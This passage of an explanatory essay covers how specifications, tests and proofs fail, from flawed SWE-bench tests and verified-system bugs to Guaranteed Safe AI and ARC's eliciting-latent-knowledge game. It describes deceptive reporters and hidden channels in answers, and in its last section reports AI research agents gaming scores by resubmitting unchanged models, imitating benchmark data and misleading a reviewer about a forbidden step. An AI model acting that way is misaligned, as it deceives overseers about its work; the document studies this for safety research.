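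In a counterexample-guided loop, a test of this kind, like a wrong answer from a person, would permanently eliminate correct programs and force the synthesizer to satisfy a requirement that nobody intended. On a benchmark, it also rewards models that have seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the problem came from.

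OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Like the problems in SWE-bench Verified, these come from the history of existing projects, so their tests and descriptions can fail to match in the same ways.

### Cases that the tests leave open

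Suppose a test suite contains only the examples 0 → 0 and 2 → 4. Both x + x and x · x pass. A solver can find the input 3, for which the programs return 6 and 9, but the suite doesn't include the correct output for 3, so we have to ask a person. Someone who knew what the diagram tool was for could also have corrected the test by saying that the name of the new function didn't matter.

As a substitute for a specification, the developers' own patch falls between a test suite and a person. PatchDiff can run the patch on any new input, as Jha's method does with obfuscated malware. But the malware's behaviour is exactly what the analyst wants to reproduce, while the patch is only one acceptable way to resolve the issue, and running it cannot show which of its details are essential.

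People can make that distinction, though not always reliably. The 82 flawed problems had all passed a review by three engineers in 2024. People also have to be able to answer the question. Most can work out the square of 3, but few could write down the exact bytes an image library should produce for a photograph.

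## Proofs against a wrong or incomplete specification

With a formal specification, nobody has to supply the right output for each new input, but someone has to write the specification and may leave out a requirement that seemed too obvious to mention. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

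A CEGIS loop can accept this program in its first round, because the synthesizer may propose it for being short and no counterexample exists. All five guarantees hold and the result is still wrong, as with the Julian calendar. A faster solver or a longer search would not help, because the loop can only find violations of requirements that are in the specification.

If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, the loop may still return a program that outputs only zeros. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input excludes that program, but still allows the output 1, 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3. The specification has to require every value to occur equally often in both lists. Even then, it doesn't limit the running time.

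A specification can also be too strict. If each number in the output must be larger than the one before it, the input 3, 3 has no acceptable output, and the loop alerts the user by reporting that no program is correct. Other excessive requirements give no such warning. For example, some SWE-bench tests reject a correct patch because it gives a function a different name from the one the tests use.

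### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even if some of them crash or the network loses messages. Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, run copies of a service on several servers and make them look like a single server. The third, Chapar, stores data with a weaker guarantee that anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

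The proofs cover only part of each system. Ordinary, unverified code called the shim layer connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The developers have to trust this layer, the specification and the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, partly with a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages and simulates disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs:

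| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out a repeated request only once. A client that receives no reply sends its request again, and a server that carried out both copies could add 2 to a counter when the client meant to add 1. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

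The developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had set out to prove linearizability, which they understood not to include filtering repeated requests, and they said an application could do that itself. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug, because applications generally expect the server to do the filtering. The two groups agreed on what the specification required, but no proof could settle whether it should have required filtering too.

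Chapar's specification bug was in a test program. One user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, and the test should confirm that anyone who sees the message can also see the photo. But after finding the message, the test checked for the message again instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

Two of the tool bugs were dangerous together. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's count of errors but stopped reading before the line reporting that the prover had crashed, so after a crash it would accept any program, including one that asserted something false. IronFleet also came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Because of the third bug, users who interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS saw a message that their files had passed.

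The shim-layer bugs did more immediate harm, and nine of the eleven could make servers crash or hang. Verdi deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between these steps destroyed data. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers communicated through a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Its developers answered that the consistency proof holds if the network behaves as assumed. This is true in the way that a Lyapunov certificate holds for the modelled dynamics.

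One bug was in code generated from a verified program. A function in that code ran out of stack memory when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. They also sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified distributed systems. Twelve concerned protocols, with at least one in each system. The unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, so the totals are not comparable, but the result suggests that verification helped in the parts of the systems it covered.

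Their explanation is that a verified component can fail only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or tools, that hides the first. IronFleet's incomplete specification did no harm because its programmers had implemented the feature it omitted anyway. A CEGIS loop lacks this protection because its synthesizer gets no information about the task beyond the specification, so nothing leads it to include a feature that the specification does not require.

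### Testing a specification

One way to find a gap in a specification is to break a correct program on purpose and run the verifier on the result. If the specification only requires ordered output, a sorting program that drops the last number still passes, which shows that the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables randomly chosen pieces of code in this way. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function they targeted. The search can be slow because IronFleet describes its protocol at two levels, and a broken version passes only if the changes at both levels match.

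Programmers call such altered programs mutants. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) uses them to score specifications written by language models, and counts a specification as complete only if the verifier rejects every mutant. The score depends on which mutants the researchers try. A mutant that passes also does not always reveal a gap in the specification, because the change may be harmless.

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that examples can test a specification before anyone has written a program. For the input 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept the output 1, 2, 3 and reject the empty list. The first example tests whether the specification is too strict, and the second tests whether it is too weak. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. (Some researchers use the two words the other way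 round.) Correct outputs alone cannot show that a specification is too weak, so testers need wrong outputs as well.

A specification may also include a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input. If the precondition for sorting were that no number occurs twice, a program could mishandle 3, 1, 3 and still satisfy the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore tests preconditions separately from requirements on the output. It also distinguishes conditions that are too strict from those that are too weak, so the result shows what to repair.

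Another test is to try to prove something that ought to follow from the specification. If the specification says only that "the output is in order", nobody can prove that the output is as long as the input, and the failed attempt reveals the gap. Fonseca and colleagues instead proved something that should not follow. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and showed that the counter could have any value after a single operation.

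People can also review a specification, which is often shorter and simpler than the program, but they can miss omissions. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the gap in IronFleet was not obvious to them at first, and Lahiri describes a specification that experts had labelled strong but automated measures showed to be incomplete. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that someone other than the specification's author write its tests.

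These methods can form a counterexample-guided loop in which the specification is the candidate and a wrong program that satisfies it is the counterexample. But no further specification defines "wrong", so a person has to judge each case.

### Specifications written by language models

Language models can write specifications far faster than people can review them. AutoCedar sometimes produced an access policy that provably met an incorrect formal target. Several studies from 2026 measure how often models write a bad specification.

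On easy tasks, language models struggle mainly with writing valid syntax in a formal language. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) tested models on Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote valid syntax in 78 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 67 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 8 per cent. On relatively simple programming problems, the specifications with valid syntax were often also precise, at least according to tests.

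TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, was harder for the 25 open-weight models tested in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). With the best of four prompting methods, 56 of 650 attempts (8.6 per cent) passed a model checker. No attempts passed with the other three methods, partly because of set-up errors such as conflicts between directories.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) shows that valid specifications of Rust programs can still be too weak. It first tests whether the specifications accept correct cases, then whether they also reject wrong ones. The wrong cases come from a programming contest in which participants try to break each other's solutions.

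| Model | Passes on correct cases (%) | Passes on correct and wrong cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 51 |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every correct case also accepted at least one incorrect one. A language model acting as reviewer missed some of the errors that testing exposed.

A mistake in existing code can make a correct specification harder to write. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had three models write specifications for C programs that violated their requirements, so a correct specification should make verification fail. Only about a third to a half of the syntactically valid specifications were correct. Counting the invalid ones, around a quarter were. GPT-5.5's specifications made verification fail most often, but only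 about a third of them were correct. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the specification is right, since a faulty program can also fail verification against a wrong specification.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) examines specifications for real software issues. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.1 per cent of the issues, but 63.6 per cent of its specifications failed an audit. The failure rate was 94.9 per cent for attempts that did not resolve the issue and 58.1 per cent for those that did. A bad specification was thus a warning sign for the patch. But most successful patches had one too, so a proof against that specification would not have been a good reason to trust them.

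### A specification for effects in the world

Sorting has a short, complete specification, even if people sometimes get it wrong. For many things that AI systems do, nobody has one. Whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe, for example, depends on the patient and on what the patient does with it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around three components:

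1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that no violation occurs, or an upper bound on the probability of one. The world model should cover all future effects that matter for the specification. Where its builders are unsure, it should preferably allow too many possibilities rather than too few, as the abstract model does in CEGAR.

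Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers may miss a failure, conditions may change after deployment, and a system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

The paper ranks possible versions of each component. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from human judges rating the system by intuition to a formal statement of everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, and a proof reaches level 9, or 10 if people can read and check it.

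Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the paper, developed the theory of CEGIS with Jha. In earlier work on verified AI from 2022, which the paper summarises, he and others proposed specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, engineers can formally require a car to keep a certain distance from every pedestrian, even though nobody can write a formula that decides whether an image shows one. They can then work out what that distance requires of the image classifier and the brakes. The proof then needs a model that relates pedestrians to camera images, so part of the difficulty moves from the specification into the world model.

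### Objections to the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. "Harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead require a system to avoid advice it believes is harmful, but this would need a reliable way to find out what the system believes. Engineers could also replace harm with something easier to measure, but a measure that normally tracks harm well may stop doing so when a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it. The sorting program is a small example of this. Programs that people write to sort lists return ordered lists, but a search for any program with ordered output can find one that always returns the empty list.

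To get around this, the paper suggests learning the specification from data about people's preferences, although the same data usually fit several different specifications. It also suggests using a conservative specification that excludes some safe behaviour along with everything dangerous. Some useful requirements are also much easier to state, for example, that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens or that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

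Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too. This fairly answers someone who prefers one of those approaches, but it does not make harm easier to define. Their suggestion that AI systems could help write specifications is more practical. An AI system could look for situations in which two proposed specifications give different verdicts, and people could decide which verdict is right. Like the distinguishing inputs in Jha's method, these situations cannot reveal a mistake that both specifications share.

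### Objections to the world model

The world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

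For ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. The proof does not supply ε, so people have to estimate it from evidence about the world.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot inspect. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Chapar's stated assumptions about the network, for example, helped to show where the system could fail.

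People are especially hard to model. The paper proposes that the model include a set of ways a person might act and that the verifier check them all. If the set includes every possible reaction, some reaction to almost any advice will lead to harm, so no useful chatbot can pass. Using a smaller set requires evidence that real people will stay within it. The paper gives a general method but no worked example for a case like this. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to critics of the proposal, asks how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology, or a specification that prevents an AI system from exploiting it.

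The reply names Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, as the two most substantial critiques. Dickson wrote that supporters of the approach expect proofs that complex AI systems in the physical world will never fail. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that the 2024 paper allows the specification to include probabilities of harm and does not depend on a failure rate of zero. This objection corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but a limit on the probability of harm still requires a definition of harm and a reliable world model. Another commenter on the reply dismissed most of the proposal as immature but considered it useful for improving software security.

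### What had been built by late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple initially led the programme, which began in mid-2024. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

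The programme has since changed course twice. ARIA stopped a planned project to train specialised AI systems for this work because general-purpose models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for formal verification and on cybersecurity.

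According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The page also describes a team working on drug supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models, and is now working with companies to develop and test applications. ARIA still describes the programme's main demonstrations as future work, and has not yet presented an AI system operating in the physical world with the kind of guarantee that the 2024 paper proposed.

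Verification has achieved more in software. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications for the cybersecurity projects, Ammann cites a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter, that expert attackers could not break into. The main obstacle was the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person-year.

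Language models may reduce this effort considerably. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, they produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. These figures measure how often the models met a specification that someone else had provided.

In 2026, researchers used a general-purpose AI system to rewrite zlib, a common compression library, in the proof language Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This property is important, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also has it, so proving that the library makes files smaller would take a further requirement.

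Ammann acknowledges in the letter that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for real systems remains hard. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people examine them, for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples.

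## Builder and breaker at the Alignment Research Center

Guaranteed Safe AI needs a formal specification of harm, which nobody has written yet. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have tried to make progress without one by acting as builders, who propose training methods, and breakers, who object to them.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, described this way of working in *My research methodology* (2021). He is looking for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story in which it leads to "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The method also has to be competitive, so it can't require many more resources than training an equally capable system without it.

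Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this into a game with five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes what the trained system should do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead.
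5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, for example by asking for more details and pointing out contradictions.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

### The diamond in the vault

The game in the 2021 report is about an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its main part is a predictor, which takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose video should get a high rating. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would also get a high rating.

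The predictor has to account for the swap to predict that video correctly, so its calculations must contain information about the swap. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to read these calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They call the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The builder first proposes training the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. A weak AI system operates the vault, so any tampering is obvious, and people label the videos. The builder hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger system does something people can't follow.

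For the test case, the breaker assumes that both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The builder wants a reporter that translates the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, this "direct translator" can look through the points to find the diamond. The breaker describes a different reporter, the "human simulator", which takes only the actions and the video and calculates what a person who saw them would believe.

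| What happens | Correct answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obvious theft | No | No | No |
| A swap for a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like the first two but none like the third. Both reporters get all the training cases right, so training may produce either. If people sometimes label a video wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

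Christiano and colleagues therefore rejected the proposal. They had argued both sides themselves, and nobody had trained a reporter. They claimed only that nothing in the proposal prevented training from producing the human simulator. Real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but in the researchers' view a strategy must not fail just because the predictor works like one.

### Better labels

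In the next proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator knows about the tampering and labels the video correctly, so a reporter that simulates the observer makes a mistake in training.

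The breaker responds by improving the bad reporter, which now simulates a person who checks for all one hundred weaknesses and so finds number 9. The bad reporter still misses some tampering in training, but only where the predictor misses it too. The direct translator is also wrong in those cases, so it never does better in training. After training, a powerful AI system might exploit something that no person understands, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory. The bad reporter would then report that nothing is wrong.

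This counterexample applies to any data set whose labels depend only on what unaided people can understand. The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach the operator new science, and Christiano and colleagues generously assume that the assistants are honest and work well. The breaker replies that training a network may discover some facts with far less computation than any process people can follow, so bringing the operator up to the predictor's level could take much more computation than training the predictor did. The proposal then fails because it is no longer competitive, even if the labels would be right.

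### A penalty for complicated reporters

The builder now tries to favour the direct translator among reporters that fit the data equally well. Training minimises

errors on the labelled answers + λ × complexity of the reporter,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Neither reporter makes errors, so the simpler one wins. The human simulator has to contain an entire human model of the world. The direct translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor, which sounds simpler.

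The human simulator has complexity H, and the direct translator has complexity T. H depends only on how people think, but T can grow with the predictor. A translator that counts the people in a room needs a fairly short procedure if the predictor tracks solid objects, a longer one if it tracks molecules, and a still longer one if it tracks atoms or fields. The penalty selects the direct translator only if T < H, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on T. They admit that the example is not very realistic and that T could not grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

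They concluded that the penalty does not work in the worst case. Nobody has measured H or T for a real system, so the penalty might still work for every predictor that anyone builds.

Another penalty targets reporters that use results the predictor computes late. The predictor works out what happens in the vault before it works out the video, so the direct translator can stop early, while the human simulator seems to need the video. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may or may not take it. A bad reporter can answer "safe" at that point, before the direct translator has enough information to answer.

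Some rounds ended less clearly. In one, the builder proposed a penalty on computation time, which might favour the direct translator because it can reuse the predictor's work. The breaker replied that the training cases might be too easy for this to matter. Christiano and colleagues saw much more hope after this counterexample than after the earlier ones, and they kept the idea for further research.

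### Compared with CEGIS

Christiano compares his method with theoretical computer science and early cryptography. He does not mention CEGIS, so the following comparison is not his own.

| | CEGIS in Sketch | Builder and breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every way of filling the holes | Any training strategy that someone can think of |
| Specification | A reference program | No plausible story of egregious misalignment, at a competitive cost |
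| Counterexample | An input | A story about a world and the system that training produces there |
| Check on the counterexample | Run both programs | People look for contradictions |
| Earlier counterexamples | Every new candidate must pass them all | Every new proposal must deal with them all |
| Acceptance | No input makes the outputs differ | Nobody can think of another story |

For ELK, the breaker's task is more precise than the table suggests. The breaker has to argue that the system understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to know this. These conditions are much easier to meet when the question is whether a diamond is in a room than when it is whether some advice is harmful. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the breaker's story could happen.

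Without CEGAR's replay check, people may accept a spurious counterexample. *My research methodology* gives an example involving imitative generalization, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the data well. In Christiano's first counterexample, an AI system simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video data off the simulation, without representing anything that people care about. He then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, which is impossible.

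Christiano still did not accept the proposal. He changed the story so that the AI system's model was only somewhat more detailed than human concepts, or just alien to them, and judged this version could happen. An input in Sketch either violates the specification or doesn't, but people can revise a story after someone refutes it, so it is hard to rule out an objection to a proposal permanently.

The specification can also change during the game. If every algorithm seems to fail, Christiano may add an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible, and discard all stories that contradict it. He may then return to a proposal he had rejected, which can't happen in CEGIS.

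### The 2022 prize

Early in 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals and published its list of counterexamples. In the announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it also gave prizes for earlier ideas to four people, including David Dalrymple, who later led Safeguarded AI. ARC expanded the list with counterexamples to these ideas, which later submissions also had to handle. The list plays the same role for the builder as the list E does in CEGIS.

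The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if ARC thought it solved all the counterexamples listed so far. ARC acknowledged that this took "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. Someone had to work out what each old counterexample implied for a new proposal, whereas Sketch checks a candidate against an old counterexample by running a program.

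Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen goes up in 1 second on the first attempt, and in half the previous time on each later one. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. Almost nothing in the vault differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers for both, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on sudden changes should therefore expose the human simulator.

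ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so the direct translator would also have to change its answers abruptly when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly.

Another group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers help a second AI system with some task. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its choice of words. ARC considered such hidden channels practically unavoidable and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed because of them. Proposals that closed these channels won prizes, even though ARC found a further counterexample. The reporter could hide information in its answers to questions that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC thought this counterexample required a substantially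 more pessimistic assumption about the world. Its judges therefore considered how far-fetched a counterexample was, while a CEGIS verifier treats all counterexamples alike.

ARC published a counterexample to every type of proposal that won a prize. One type compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. ARC was not sure that the bad system in its counterexample to this type could run in a reasonable time, so that counterexample may be spurious.

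### If nobody finds a counterexample

At best, Christiano expects to have convincing arguments that a training method is safe, and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure story. He does not expect a proof. He would then build the system and look for failures in experiments. The breaker's stories are not a random sample of the situations that could arise, so we can't calculate how likely the breaker is to miss a failure the way we can for random tests.

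A breaker's failure to find a counterexample is stronger evidence for a proposal when the search was thorough, and the prize gives some evidence of how thoroughly ARC had searched. Most of the proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered. But several submissions contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, so its failure to find a counterexample before the contest did not mean that nobody could find one.

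The game may never end either, because there is no limit on the number of strategies or stories. CEGIS can report that no candidate is correct. Christiano's substitute, when he can't think of a new algorithm, is to try to combine the existing failure stories into a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible. He would count this as a second kind of success because it could show which further assumptions are necessary. But a story that applies to every known strategy may not apply to the next one, whereas Sketch's report covers its whole candidate space.

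### Is the worst case the right standard?

Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI systems may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They therefore want one that works however capable the systems become. Christiano adds that aiming for this may even make research easier. It often takes less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can use simple examples without predicting what future AI systems will look like.

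The standard can also reject useful methods. If the complexity penalty worked for 99 out of 100 predictors that people might build, the breaker would still win with the hundredth. A method with one improbable weakness is rejected just like a method that almost always fails, because the likelihood of each failure doesn't count in the game. A commenter on *My research methodology* contrasts Christiano's standard with a "typical-case" one, which accepts a method if people have tried hard to find failures and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome. The commenter expects the better AI companies to use the typical-case standard.

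Christiano answers that theoretical and experimental work should go on at the same time. In 2021 he thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that theory would produce no major insights and that only experimental work would matter. He and his colleagues also expected some of the simple approaches in their report to be useful in practice. When they reject a strategy, they mean only that it does not solve the worst-case problem. This largely answers the objection, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to choose among the rejected strategies, because the game does not rank them.

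Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. He gave himself a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story. In a reply to comments, he agreed that nobody should expect to build a bridge that holds in the worst case. But he said that if his own code started searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would think he had made an avoidable mistake, much like a programmer whose software has a security hole. He called this an intuition and listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

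### From stories to numbers

Christiano notes that modern cryptography also began with stories about how someone might learn a secret. Researchers only gradually arrived at precise definitions such as semantic security, which specifies what an eavesdropper must be unable to work out from an encrypted message. ARC has since looked for formal targets too. It wants to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, and to use the explanation to predict when that behaviour will change.

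ARC began with heuristic arguments, which lead to an estimate without proving it. Suppose a network gives a dangerous output only when 20 internal conditions all hold, and each holds for half of all inputs. If the conditions are independent, the output has probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A test on a thousand random inputs would almost certainly miss it. If someone then shows that two conditions always occur together, the estimate doubles to 2⁻¹⁹. A heuristic argument treats things as independent until somebody points out a connection. Later arguments can therefore overturn its result, which can't happen to a valid proof.

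This work has led to a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle is that an algorithm that uses a network's internal structure should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher writes that the principle has produced many concrete technical problems and that ARC's earlier overviews leave out much of what is now central to its work.

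One such problem is to estimate the average output of a network whose weights are random numbers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for wide networks of a simple type. A counterexample is a network on which the method is less accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, and anyone can check it by calculating both errors. ARC has also started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for such networks. Entries can be compared with the correct number, whereas the judges of the 2022 prize had to assess arguments.

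Networks with random weights do nothing useful, however, and the 2026 paper lists trained networks and networks chosen to defeat the method as key open problems. Both may require information about how the network was produced. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether such methods can match sampling when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the estimate has to be extremely accurate. A correct estimate of how often a network gives a certain output would also cover only part of what the breaker was looking for, because someone still has to decide which outputs are dangerous.

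### AI systems as builders

ELK is difficult because people can't tell whether an answer is right. Many other failures already have benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems work on ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. They contrast these failures with ELK, which they describe as hard to supervise.

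In each run, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. If a monitor approved the code, the copy trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated

share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

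where the baseline is the score before training and 1 is a perfect score. The overall result was the geometric mean of these shares. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4, while their ordinary average is 0.57. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The program also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

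Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the AI researchers had not known about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For deception, Anthropic's page reports that the AI researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. The best AI method did only 20 per cent better than the best of those proposals.

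### Benchmarks in place of a specification

The benchmarks and tests of general ability took the place of a specification in this study. They are precise enough for a machine to apply, but they cover only the cases someone included. Chen and colleagues found that raising the score on a single benchmark did not lead to general improvements.

The AI researchers saw only scores, never the test cases that failed. In CEGIS, the synthesizer can safely see every counterexample because the verifier still searches all the other inputs. A benchmark tests only its own cases, so a model trained on them could get a perfect score without behaving any better elsewhere. Hiding the cases prevents this, but then a new method doesn't have to handle the cases an earlier one failed. The AI researchers could learn from earlier attempts through a shared forum. Without the forum, one run on sycophancy closed 17.1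 per cent of the gap instead of 23.3, though a single run is weak evidence.

Some of the AI researchers tried to improve their scores without improving the model. A second check by Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten used training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight misled the reviewer about a forbidden step, with some attempts falling into more than one group. One of the resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a method that the study reported.

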